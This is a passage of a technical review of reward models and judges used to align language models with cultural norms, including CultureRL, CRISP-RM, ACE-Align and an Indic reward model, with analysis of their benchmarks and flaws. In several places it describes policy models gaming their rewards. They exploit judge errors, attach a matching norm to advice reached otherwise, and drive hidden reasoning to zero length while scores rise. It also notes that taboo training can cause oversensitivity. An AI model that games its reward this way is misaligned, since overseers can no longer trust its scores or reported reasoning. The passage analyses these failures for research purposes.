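The survey score is also a weak test of whether a model captures the spread of opinion. If a country splits 60/40 on a two-option question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 76, using logarithms to base 2. A model that picks each option half the time, whatever the country, scores 99. Even on an 80/20 split, the second model scores higher, 93 to 89. Real survey questions often have more options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table. Still, scores of 81 to 85 don't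 rule out a model that mostly repeats the majority view, which is the behavior the reward favors.

Zhao and colleagues also compared open-ended answers to 100 value-related questions from PRISM. GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs and chose CultureRL's over those from fine-tuning in most countries. But GPT-4o was given the country's full list of value statements while judging, so an answer could win by agreeing with the statements used to reward answers during training, whether or not anyone from that country would have liked it.

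In the Turkish and Iraqi cases that the paper describes, the fine-tuned model chose the majority option on the survey question but gave general advice when it had to write freely. CultureRL's answers were shorter, more decisive, and closer to the national statement.

Whether decisiveness is an improvement depends on the question. In the Iraqi case, someone asks whether they should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral after cutting off their family completely. One of the Iraqi value statements is strong agreement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The CultureRL model's answer was yes, and it described the family's well-being as "a fundamental responsibility" without mentioning the estrangement. The fine-tuned model's answer mentioned that the person might feel conflicted. The survey question was about adult children in general, so the results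 can't show what Iraqis would tell someone who had left a violent home, for example.

To check GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the researchers labelled 101 answers from the untrained policy model against all the Chinese value statements. GPT-4o-mini matched their labels on 81.19% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.71. This is respectable for a three-way choice, but 19 of the 101 rewards were wrong. GRPO can turn one such mistake into a large update. If one answer in a group of four gets a false +1 and the other three are evasive, its advantage is +1.5.

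The check covered only China, and accuracy could be different for Iraq or Bangladesh. It tested whether GPT-4o-mini reads a statement and an answer correctly, but not whether the statements describe China well. The check also used answers from before training. A policy model that trains against a judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, so accuracy may be lower on later answers.

### Retrieving single norms or whole clusters

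CultureRL shows the judge every statement in the matched cluster. A more obvious design would retrieve the few statements most similar to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried that with the top five, and they also tried using all the statements every time. The survey scores were:

| Statements shown to the judge | Iraq | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cluster | 86.35 | 79.98 | 76.72 |
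| All statements | 82.84 | 78.50 | 76.63 |
| Five most similar | 72.34 | 77.88 | 75.75 |
| (No training) | 70.80 | 71.45 | 74.37 |

Retrieving five statements did worst in all three countries. In Iraq it barely improved on the untrained model, and on Hofstede's questionnaire it did worse, with the distance rising from 82 before training to 155. In the United States, though, the three designs were within a point of one another, so the case for clusters depends heavily on the results from Iraq.

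Zhao and colleagues suggest that item-by-item retrieval lacks coverage or stability. Coverage seems likely to matter on this benchmark, because if some statements rarely make the top five, the policy model gets little practice on topics that the benchmark then tests. On content moderation, which has no such overlap between the statements and the test, retrieving five statements beat using all of them in every country (46.4 against 43.9 in Iraq, for instance), though it still did worse than the matched cluster.

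A retrieved statement may also resemble the question without applying to it. The Iraqi statement about caring for parents is close in meaning to the question about the care home, but the person's estrangement may change the answer completely. Embeddings measure whether two texts are about similar things, which is a poor guide to whether a rule applies.

NormCraft, the norm-writing model from the previous section, provides a direct comparison between retrieved and newly written norms. It supplies no reward. Its norms go into the prompt of a separate model, which uses them to write an answer and whose weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues compared this with retrieving the three closest norms from 2,016 sentences taken from NormCraft's own training data. GPT-5.6-Luna then checked the answers to 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark with a reference norm for each question:

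| Guidance given to the answering model | Answers with a matching norm | Average share of norm claims that match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Three norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Three norms retrieved by embedding | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| Norms written by an untrained model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms written by NormCraft | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Retrieved norms were slightly worse than no norms. The drop was much larger on questions from CultureBank, where the share of answers with a matching norm fell from 81.3% to between 45% and 50%. Passing the retrieved norms through the untrained norm writer first lowered both measures on SafeWorld and raised both on CultureBank, compared with letting it write norms unaided.

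The collection grew out of only 610 norm statements from 124 countries and regions, or about five each, so it may often have lacked the right norm. CultureRL has 62 statements per country, but they are about broad attitudes. For a question about what to wear at a family dinner, either collection could easily return a statement that is on topic but doesn't help.

A poorly matched norm probably does more harm in a reward than in a prompt. A model can, at least in principle, ignore an irrelevant norm in its prompt. In CultureRL, the judge scores the answer against whatever statements the program selects, and the resulting update also changes how the policy model answers later questions. The judge can return 0 when a statement is unrelated to the answer, which offers some protection, but this helps little when the statement is on the right topic and overlooks something important about the case.

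### Rewards built from the full survey distribution

CultureRL discards the percentages, but *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes two rewards that use the whole distribution of survey answers, as baselines for its own method. The models answer as a person from one of 14 countries, with details such as gender and education.

The simpler reward is an answer's popularity. If 60% of people chose A and 40% chose B, then A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.4. Luo and colleagues used it with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. This looks as if it should teach the model the 60/40 split, but it doesn't. If the model answers A with probability m, its expected reward is:

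0.6m + 0.4(1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.2m

The expected reward keeps rising until m reaches 1. A model that matches the population exactly earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always says A earns 0.60. The best strategy is to give the majority answer every time, even if the split is 51/49. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the policy model short of that point, but the reward always pushes towards it.

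Rewarding exact matches with individual respondents has the same effect. If the program picks a respondent at random and gives a reward of 1 for a match, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, make this point about training models to imitate survey respondents.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the majority answer as the target but first tried to remove disagreement. They described World Values Survey respondents by 11 characteristics, including country, age, income and religion. If people with identical profiles answered a question differently, the researchers discarded that combination of profile and question. They then used GRPO to reward the policy model for matching the remaining answer, with a small extra reward for correct formatting.

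The agreement this produces is partly illusory, because only about 33% of the samples share a profile with another sample. The rest presumably come from profiles with a single respondent, where disagreement is impossible. The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched 48.6% of answers for unseen profiles, about the same as GPT-4o's 48.5%. If these profiles determined people's views, one might expect a better result.

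**The log-ratio reward.** Luo and colleagues' other reward depends on how often the model already gives an answer:

reward = ln(share of people who chose the answer / share of the model's samples that chose it)

They limit the reward to between −2 and 2. With the same 60/40 split, a model that answers A 80% of the time receives about −0.29 for A and +0.69 for B, so it should shift towards B. Once its answers match the population, both receive 0, so the majority answer has no permanent advantage.

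This reward can fail because GRPO only uses differences within a group. Luo and colleagues add half a count to each option to avoid dividing by zero, so if all eight sampled answers are A, the model's share for A is 8.5/9, or 0.94, and every answer earns −0.45. The group's mean is also −0.45, so every advantage is 0 and this reward doesn't change the model. The negative reward is correct, since the model answers A too often, but the group contains no B to reinforce. This happens more often when the model is more lopsided. If it answers A 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only A.

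GRPO's division by the standard deviation is also a problem here because it magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose five answers are A and three are B, which is about as close to 60/40 as eight answers can get. Rewards of −0.02 for A and +0.03 for B become advantages of −0.72 and +1.21.

Luo and colleagues tested both rewards on two models. These are the scores for people described by country and one other characteristic, where 100 would be a perfect match with the survey distribution:

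| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 81.25 | 78.33 |
| Popularity reward, with PPO | 80.42 | 76.16 |
| Log-ratio reward, with GRPO | 83.85 | 77.90 |
| ACE-Align | 85.87 | 83.54 |

The popularity reward made both models worse, as the calculation suggests. The log-ratio reward helped Llama but not Qwen. The comparison changes the training method along with the reward, so it can't show how much each contributed. It has one clear advantage over CultureRL's main test, because the models trained on the World Values Survey but were tested on questions from a different survey for 11 of the 14 countries.

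ACE-Align itself uses no reward. It first trains the model on the most common answer for each kind of person, then trains it to reproduce how the distribution of answers shifts when one characteristic changes, for instance from urban to rural. It uses the model's probabilities for all the options, so it can correct the probability of an answer the model would almost never sample.

Ma and colleagues still use GRPO, but they keep a running average across batches of how often the model gives each answer, separately for each question and demographic group. An answer's reward is the share of people who gave it minus the model's running average for that answer. They add a second reward for matching the individual respondent. Eight identical sampled answers would still provide no training signal, but the running average makes the estimate of the model's answer frequencies less dependent on one small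 set of samples.

They tested this on US opinion surveys with a 4-billion-parameter model. Rewarding accuracy alone gave an average divergence of 0.1036. Adding the distribution reward cut it to 0.0679, and accuracy stayed about the same (52.4% against 51.6%). On questions the model hadn't seen, divergence fell less, from 0.1030 to 0.0879.

As a crude baseline, Ma and colleagues assigned every respondent the same overall distribution for each question. The divergence was 0.0071, far lower than that of either trained model, but the baseline captured none of the differences between groups. A reward model could likewise match the averages for a country such as Turkey without capturing which people there disagree with each other.

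### Reputation scores

A judge's score can also guide a model without changing its weights. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) built 1,264 role-play scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A small language model pursues a social goal in conversation with a character from one of these countries, played by a larger model. The character should grant the goal only if the small model follows the relevant norms. The small model is not told these norms, which come from the Cultural Atlas and CultureBank.

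After the conversation, a judge gives the small model a reputation score of 1 if it followed the norms, 0 if it followed them partially and −1 if it broke them. The scale resembles CultureRL's, except that a 0 in CultureRL means the answer had nothing to do with the norms. In the most successful version, the small model then processes the conversation and its score, infers which norms applied, and stores them as notes in a memory. In later conversations, it receives the notes from the two most similar scenarios.

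All six models that Liu and colleagues tested improved with this memory. The best model's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.34, while the two Llama models stayed slightly below zero. Every model did best in New Zealand, and scores were generally lowest in China and Japan. Each scenario came up three times, and the notes always included those from its earlier rounds, so much of the practice was on scenarios the models had already seen. The gains were smaller on new scenarios from the same countries, at 0.12 and 0.06 points for the two models tested.

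Human evaluators accepted 91.67% of 60 judgements by Gemma4-31B, but only 73.3% of 60 by Qwen3-32B, a model of about the same size. These figures aren't comparable with CultureRL's 81%, because the evaluators reviewed the judges' verdicts, whereas Zhao and colleagues labelled the answers.

A norm stored in memory is easier to correct than one CultureRL has trained into the model's weights, because a person can read a stored note such as "present business cards with both hands" and delete it if it's wrong.

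The memory depends on what the judge counts as correct. In a small experiment with 15 scenarios, Liu and colleagues reversed real norms to create ones that no community holds, such as showing respect to children instead of seniors. With the memory, the model began to pick up these invented norms, and its average score rose from −0.42 to −0.03.

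## Training a reward model on answers graded against written norms

CultureRL's judge has to read a country's value statements every time it scores an answer. Yuan and colleagues instead use written norms earlier, to train the reward model. In *CRISP*, a large language model grades thousands of answers with the relevant norm as a reference, and a small scalar reward model, CRISP-RM, learns to predict which answers got the higher grades. CRISP-RM then scores new answers given only the name of the culture, the scenario, the question and the answer, so any information about German gifts has to be in its weights.

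### Writing scenarios that hide the norm

The norms come from CulturalBench (734), FORK (177) and NormAd (725). NormAd already contains written norms, but the other two datasets consist of quiz questions, so a DeepSeek model turned each question and its correct answer into a one-sentence norm. Removing duplicates left 1,629 norms.

GPT-5.5 then invented up to three settings for each norm, varying the time, the place and the relationship between the people. For each setting, a language model wrote a short scenario and a practical question. The scenario has to make the norm relevant without stating it, since otherwise a model could simply read off the answer. A checking loop tests this:

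1. One copy of GPT-5.5 answers the question and guesses which norm applies, without access to the real one.
2. A second copy, which has the norm, checks whether the advice is appropriate, whether the guess matches the norm, whether details in the scenario support the guess, whether the reasoning supports the advice, and whether the scenario gives the norm away.
3. If everything passes, the program keeps the question. If only the evidence or the reasoning is weak, GPT-5.5 answers again with some guidance. If the advice or the guess is wrong, or the scenario gives the norm away, another copy rewrites the scenario.
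4. The program discards a question that still fails after five rounds.

This produced 4,430 questions covering 1,619 of the 1,629 norms. Such a high survival rate is a little worrying, because the loop checks that a scenario points to its norm but doesn't check the norm itself. When GPT-5.5 can't guess a norm, the loop rewrites the scenario until the guess succeeds, even though GPT-5.5 might not know the norm or the norm might be wrong.

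The researchers used 3,521 questions for training and 449 for validation. They kept 222 more, all based on norms from NormAd, as a test set called NormCompass. They split the questions by norm, so the test norms don't appear in the training questions.

### From grades to a reward

Ten language models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered each question, and the researchers generated further answers of deliberately varied quality. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them all from 1 to 5. These are the grades, with invented answers to the German gift question:

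| Grade | Meaning | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly wrong advice | Thank everyone and open it at home. |
| 2 | Mostly wrong, but something reduces the harm | Open it at home, but explain why and send the group a photo tonight. |
| 3 | Mixed, or too vague to judge | Do whatever feels natural in the moment. |
| 4 | Right action with a minor flaw | Open it now, but don't spend long on thanks. |
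| 5 | Fully appropriate | Open it now and thank the group. |

The grade depends only on the practical advice, so an answer gets no credit for naming the norm. Advice to check local customs doesn't count as a solution unless it leads to a suitable action. If a person is unsure about a farewell gift, an answer that only recommends quietly asking a German colleague would probably get no more than 3, even though asking might be a good idea.

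The researchers then formed pairs of answers to the same question, left out ties, and kept at most eight pairs per question. Each pair records only which answer had the higher grade, so a pair graded 5 and 4 looks the same in training as a pair graded 5 and 1. They trained two versions of CRISP-RM, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The raw scores have no fixed range, so the researchers rescaled them for GRPO using 2,566 validation answers. With σ for the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry model, 1 / (1 + e^−x):

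reward = σ((raw score + 2.08) / 6.89)

Here −2.08 is the median raw score and 6.89 is a measure of spread based on the middle half of the scores, which become rewards between about 0.31 and 0.64. Only shifting and scaling the scores would make almost no difference, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The S-shape matters because it keeps one extreme score from dominating a group.

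A penalty for bad formatting partly undoes this. The policy model must return its answer and reasoning in a fixed format, and malformed output gets a reward of −5. Suppose eight answers score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer that scores 0.3 has an advantage of −1.0, so training makes it less likely. If the last answer is malformed and scores −5 instead, the advantage of the 0.3 answer becomes +0.23, and training makes it more likely. The gap in advantage between the best and worst valid answers also shrinks to about a quarter of a point. A model that often gets the format wrong will therefore mostly learn formatting at first.

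### A second reward for recognising the norm

CRISP-RM scores the advice, and a policy model could give good advice for the wrong reason. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a norm-grounding reward from a classifier built on Qwen3-8B. The classifier sees the norm. It reads the policy model's answer and written reasoning and estimates the probability that they rest on that norm:

total reward = CRISP reward + λ × P(grounded)

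Suppose one answer has a CRISP reward of 0.65 and a grounding probability of 0.2, and another has 0.60 and 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.67 and 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69, so the second answer ranks higher. In most of the researchers' tests, λ values of 0.1 and 0.2 came close to the best result.

The classifier's F1 score, averaged over its two labels, was 94.7% on the validation set and 88.3% on a separate test set of only 117 examples. The classifier's input includes the reasoning that the policy model writes for the reader but not the hidden reasoning before it, so the policy model could learn to add a fitting norm to advice it had reached in some other way.

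GPT-5.6 Sol also rated how well each model's reasoning identified the norm, on a scale from 0 (missed or wrong) to 2 (clear and correct). For valid outputs from Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 0.85 before training to 1.20 after training with CRISP-RM and 1.27 with both rewards. For the other two policy models, the average was also lowest before training and highest with both rewards.

The researchers then grouped questions by how well the untrained model had recognised the norm. Where it had missed the norm, training with CRISP-RM raised the average answer grade from 2.29 to 3.17. Where it had recognised the norm clearly, training with CRISP-RM lowered the grade from 4.77 to 4.44, and training with both rewards lowered it to 4.63.

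Both changes would probably appear to some extent without any training. The researchers sampled one answer per question and used it to form the groups, so lucky answers would collect in the top group and unlucky ones in the bottom. A second sample from the untrained model would also tend to fall closer to the middle, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Choosing among sampled answers

For the best-of-N test, six small open models each wrote 16 answers per question, and each reward model picked its favourite. The table shows average results over the six:

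| Reward model | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP-RM, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP-RM, 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| Skywork Reward V2 Qwen3, 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| QRM Gemma-2, 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |

CRISP-RM came first on both tests. On NormCompass, its smaller version narrowly beat a general reward model more than 100 times its size. However, INF-ORM beat the 4-billion-parameter CRISP-RM in two of the twelve NormCompass comparisons, which covered six answering models at two sample sizes (8 and 16).

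The second benchmark, *CultureForest* (2026), has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In one question, a young man at an engagement party in Kabul wonders how to greet his female cousin. The norms are to gesture with the right hand, never to wink at the opposite sex, and to avoid touching them in front of people one doesn't know well. Yuan and colleagues used the open-ended version of the 1,870 questions about countries in their own data.

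A small classifier decides whether an answer satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral. With S, N and V for the average probabilities of these labels, the score works out as:

score = 100 × (S − 0.5N − V)

Strict norms count twice as much as norms that people may sometimes break. If violations are close to zero, as they usually are on this benchmark, a gain of 1.5 points means answers satisfy one more norm in every hundred. CRISP-RM's 3.3-point gain over random choice is then a real but small improvement, about two more norms satisfied in every hundred.

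The general reward models did worse than random choice, and all of them did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8. Something they reward in an answer tends to lower its CultureForest score.

### Training policy models

Yuan and colleagues then trained three policy models with GRPO, using the 4-billion-parameter CRISP-RM. They compared it with Skywork Reward V2, a general reward model of the same size, and with a reward called CuSiR. In the results below, "valid" means that malformed outputs are left out:

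| Policy model and reward | NormCompass | CultureForest | CultureForest, valid | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, no training | 3.27 | 56.18 | 56.72 | 73.07 |
| CuSiR | 3.08 | 24.52 | 25.30 | 69.53 |
| Skywork | 3.52 | 23.96 | 24.29 | 76.66 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.60 | 58.13 | 80.19 |
| CRISP-RM and norm grounding | 3.86 | 60.28 | 61.46 | 77.91 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, no training | 3.71 | 60.07 | 60.69 | 69.59 |
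| CuSiR | 3.59 | 26.13 | 27.76 | 67.86 |
| Skywork | 3.60 | 29.39 | 31.88 | 72.42 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.95 | 60.08 | 60.87 | 74.09 |
| CRISP-RM and norm grounding | 4.01 | 58.75 | 61.24 | 74.41 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, no training | 2.29 | 39.93 | 46.99 | 55.83 |
| CuSiR | 2.16 | 20.99 | 23.30 | 53.43 |
| Skywork | 2.77 | 31.92 | 33.07 | 61.77 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.02 | 51.79 | 56.14 | 60.47 |
| CRISP-RM and norm grounding | 3.09 | 53.72 | 57.14 | 57.24 |

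CRISP-RM improved every policy model on NormCompass, but its results on CultureForest varied by model. Qwen3-8B gained 0.01 points with CRISP-RM and lost 1.32 with the norm-grounding reward added. Malformed outputs explain the loss, since the score on valid answers alone rose by 0.55 points, though that is still a very small gain. The DeepSeek model gained the most, 11.86 points with CRISP-RM alone. Some of that came from better formatting, and the gain among valid answers was 9.15 points.

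*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third benchmark, CulShield. Yuan and colleagues used its yes/no questions about taboos, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, a gift that implies his wife is unfaithful. CRISP-RM again improved all three models, although Skywork did better with the DeepSeek model. Adding the norm-grounding reward lowered the score for two of the three models.

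A model could get better at such questions just by becoming more cautious. CulShield has a separate set of questions to detect this, such as whether it is acceptable to give a Saudi man a green hat (it is), but Yuan and colleagues don't report results for that set. In a separate study, He and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on taboos did make them oversensitive, and reduced the problem by adding training examples based on the World Values Survey.

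A model can answer questions about taboos correctly and still violate them. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the taboo questions correctly but gave an offensive or harmful answer to 87% of the questions that hid a taboo inside an ordinary request.

According to the paper's appendix, the CuSiR baseline is Yuan and colleagues' own version of a reward that combines cultural fit, social behaviour and politeness. The paper cites no source for the original method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores each part, and the weights change during training. The model receives the written norm when it scores cultural fit, but this evidently didn't help enough.

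Llama-3-8B is a weak judge by 2026 standards, so CuSiR's failure is weak evidence against using rewards from judges that read the norm. A more informative baseline would use GPT-5.6 Sol's grades directly as the reward during training. If that worked as well as CRISP-RM, the main benefit of training a separate reward model would be lower cost. The GRPO comparison also omitted INF-ORM, the strongest general reward model on NormCompass.

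### Why scores collapsed on CultureForest

Training Qwen3-4B with Skywork or CuSiR cut its CultureForest score by more than half. The scores barely change when malformed outputs are excluded (24.29 against 23.96 for Skywork), so the drop comes from much lower scores on valid answers rather than from formatting errors.

It is harder to say whether the models' judgement got worse, because a low CultureForest score can come from answers that break norms or from answers that don't address them. If violations stayed near zero, the fall from 56.72 to 24.29 means the share of satisfied norms dropped from about 71% to 50% and the share of neutral verdicts rose by the same amount. If satisfied norms became violations instead, a shift of about 16 percentage points would produce the same fall. Yuan and colleagues don't break the scores down by verdict.

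Neutral verdicts seem more likely. In the models that *CultureForest* tested, violations never exceeded 1.5%, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.75 with roughly half its verdicts neutral. An answer can also earn a neutral verdict by being short. For example, telling the young man in Kabul to put his right hand on his chest and greet his cousin with a smile is good advice, but it could be judged neutral on a norm about winking because it doesn't mention winking.

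Qwen3-4B also improved on NormCompass after training with Skywork, from 3.37 to 3.52 among valid answers, which also suggests that its cultural judgement had not collapsed. NormCompass tests one decisive action per question, while CultureForest tests three norms, so Skywork may have taught the model to give narrower answers that still got the main point right. Counting the neutral and violating answers and measuring their lengths would show whether it did.

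### Appropriate, generic and opposite answers

Fluent, polite answers can fool a reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that existing ones judge cultural answers largely on surface features. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write three answers for each of 100 NormCompass scenarios:

- The **appropriate** answer follows the norm.
- The **generic** answer sounds just as polite and sensible but leaves out or blurs the action that matters.
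- The **opposite** answer has the same tone and about the same length but reverses the action, with a plausible excuse.

GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the answers separately, and the researchers kept the 71 sets whose answers it ranked in the intended order. CRISP-RM recovered this order more consistently than the general reward models. The general models were good at scoring appropriate answers above generic ones, but much less reliable at scoring them above opposite ones.

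This pattern suggests that the general models reward definite advice. The appropriate and opposite answers both recommend something specific, while the generic answer is vague, so a model that gives higher scores to definite advice will score the generic answer lowest even if it has learned none of the norms. To rank the other two correctly, it must have learned which action is right.

The German farewell gift is one of these cases, and the general models preferred the opposite answer, which advises opening it later. CRISP-RM hadn't trained on this norm, so its preference for opening the gift at once presumably came from related norms or from what its base model had already learned.

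The rule about opening gifts, like the other NormAd rules, comes from the Cultural Atlas. GPT-5.5 chose the office farewell as the setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the competing answers and confirmed their order. CRISP-RM's preference agrees with the written rule, so it counts as a success on this test. But no one asked people who work in German offices what they do with a farewell gift, or whether they would mind if a colleague took it home unopened.

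Yuan and colleagues warn against using the reward model to make assumptions about people based only on their cultural identity. That may be hard to avoid, because the model takes a culture's name as an input and returns only one number.

### When the same language model labels and marks

GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers used to train CRISP-RM. It also marked NormCompass, rated how well the models recognised norms, and wrote and filtered the three-answer test. If GPT-5.6 Sol has a bias, such as overrating confident advice, CRISP-RM could have learned it from those grades, while the general reward models could not. Copying the bias would then be scored as cultural understanding on all these tests.

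The researchers' human check partly addresses this problem. Two annotators who could see the norm graded 100 answers on the same scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.700 between the two annotators and 0.732 between the annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so both figures support only tentative conclusions.

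These results show that GPT-5.6 Sol applies a written norm to an answer about as people do. They can't establish whether the norm is right, because the annotators had to grade against it too. A German annotator who would take the gift home unopened would still have to give that answer a low grade. The 100 answers were also spread across 19 cultural groups, and about five answers per group is too few to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol does worse on, say, Ukraine than on the United States.

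CultureForest is a more independent check because a different model grades the answers. This classifier has only 0.8 billion parameters and learned partly from human labels. Its developers tested it on answers from seven models whose outputs it hadn't trained on. It agreed with the human labels 81% to 86% of the time and beat GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus as a judge for all but one of the seven. CRISP-RM's best-of-N lead on CultureForest therefore can't come only from copying GPT-5.6 Sol.

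CultureForest takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, as NormAd does. Some of its norms may therefore appear, reworded, in CRISP-RM's training data, and Yuan and colleagues report no check for this. The two papers also share authors, including Yangfan Ye and Xiaocheng Feng. CultureForest's annotators, like NormCompass's, had to judge by the written norm, so neither group could correct a mistake in the Atlas.

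To help separate cultural knowledge from imitation of the grader, the researchers could have GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same training answers without the norms, then train a second reward model on those grades. If CRISP-RM still outperformed this second model, that would be better evidence that the written norms made the difference.

Other designs rely less on a judge. *CulSTAR* (2026), a method for reducing cultural drift over a conversation, takes about 40% of its positive reward from rule-based checks and about 60% from a separate language model. Fixed rules can't acquire a bias toward confident advice, but they compare the model's behaviour with annotations, so the result still depends on who made the annotations.

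### A reward model for Indian languages

The Indian company Gnani.AI built a reward model with even less human checking. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe it as an unreleased experiment alongside their language model for English and eight Indian languages. It scores answers for general helpfulness and uses no written norms, so it does not necessarily reflect Indian values even though it covers Indian languages.

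The team collected pairs of answers to prompts in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. About 70% of the prompts were translations from English. Two language models wrote the answers, and Google's Gemini Flash labelled which answer it preferred in 98,327 pairs. The team used these labels and some other data to train a generative reward model with 26 billion parameters. The reward model writes out its reasoning, scores both answers for helpfulness and has to pick a winner.

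This model scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, so the result isn't evidence about Indian users. Raj and colleagues say they haven't validated the model against human preferences in Indian languages. A Tamil speaker's preferences might be quite different from Gemini Flash's, especially for prompts originally written in English, and the experiment would not detect the difference.

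They then used the reward model to train a policy model. It gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark, 8.8 on a test of general knowledge and 4.4 on following instructions in Indian languages. But several other abilities got worse:

- **Short answers.** On tasks that ask for a phrase from a text, the policy model began to wrap the phrase in a full sentence. The right phrase appeared about as often as before, but scores fell by 24 to 38 points because the tests penalise extra words.
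- **The requested language.** When it had to write in English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. Instead of translating, the model often copied the Indian-language text.
- **Reasoning.** The reward model never saw the policy model's hidden reasoning, so its length drifted. When the team added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the reward model's scores went up.

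The team replaced the bonus with a penalty that applies only above a generous limit. It also tried to restore balance by drawing 30% of the prompts from maths and multiple-choice tasks that a program can mark. The program discards any group of 16 answers that are all right or all wrong, since such a group gives GRPO nothing to compare. If the policy model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability:

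p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

For a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, that is 44%. The reward model has to rank every pair, so the program kept all of its groups but discarded between 35% and 49% of the others. The planned 70:30 mix became roughly 80:20, and the team stopped the run.

Training the policy model to imitate the word-by-word probabilities of its own earlier version worked better. This recovered 81% of the losses and kept many of the gains, but it lowered scores on some tasks that had been fine, including school maths in Indian languages (by 4.8 points).

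Raj and colleagues noticed these problems because they tested translation, maths and short answers as well as the skills they wanted to improve. Yuan and colleagues report only cultural benchmarks, so they could have missed a similar loss in the models they trained with CRISP-RM.

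## Training a reward model on a community's own preferences

CRISP-RM learned about gift-giving in Germany from written rules and a language model's grades. A developer could instead ask people in Germany which answers they prefer and train a reward model on their choices. This avoids relying on a guidebook, but people often choose an answer because it is helpful rather than because it fits their values. The result also depends on who chooses, which answers they see, and whether anyone else judges the same answers.

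### Three collections of human judgements

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched the US and UK samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English, so a Chilean participant, for example, mostly rated answers in English.

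Participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers asked each of them for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four language models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the first prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation with two answers per turn. Only one person rated each set of answers, although a few participants happened to ask the same question, such as whether God exists.

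*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) relied on far fewer people. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated the cultural appropriateness of answers from nine language models on a scale from 1 to 10. The 3,490 questions are in those three languages. Some come from CulturalBench, CultureBank and FORK, and native speakers wrote 646 new ones, drawing partly on posts they found about culture shock.

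Nine more annotators each rated the answers to a sample of 75 questions, so most answers seem to have only one rating. Krippendorff's alpha between the first and second ratings was 0.84 to 0.92, which is very high for a matter of taste. But many of the questions have a correct answer, and locals don't always know it. Native speakers could immediately answer 93% of the questions about Japanese everyday life, but only 17% of those about things specific to Japanese culture.

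Community Alignment, the third dataset, was designed so that many people judge the same answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. They chose the best of four answers to prepared prompts and to their own, and made 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people judged the same set of answers.

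The researchers had trouble recruiting a cross-section of each country. Men make up 69% of the Indian annotators, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. The dataset includes subsets, with 2,215 people in total, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education.

### Why Community Alignment changed the candidate answers

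People can only choose between the answers they see. Suppose someone who would find it comforting to hear about their faith tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. If all four answers offer secular advice, they can't express this preference by choosing one.

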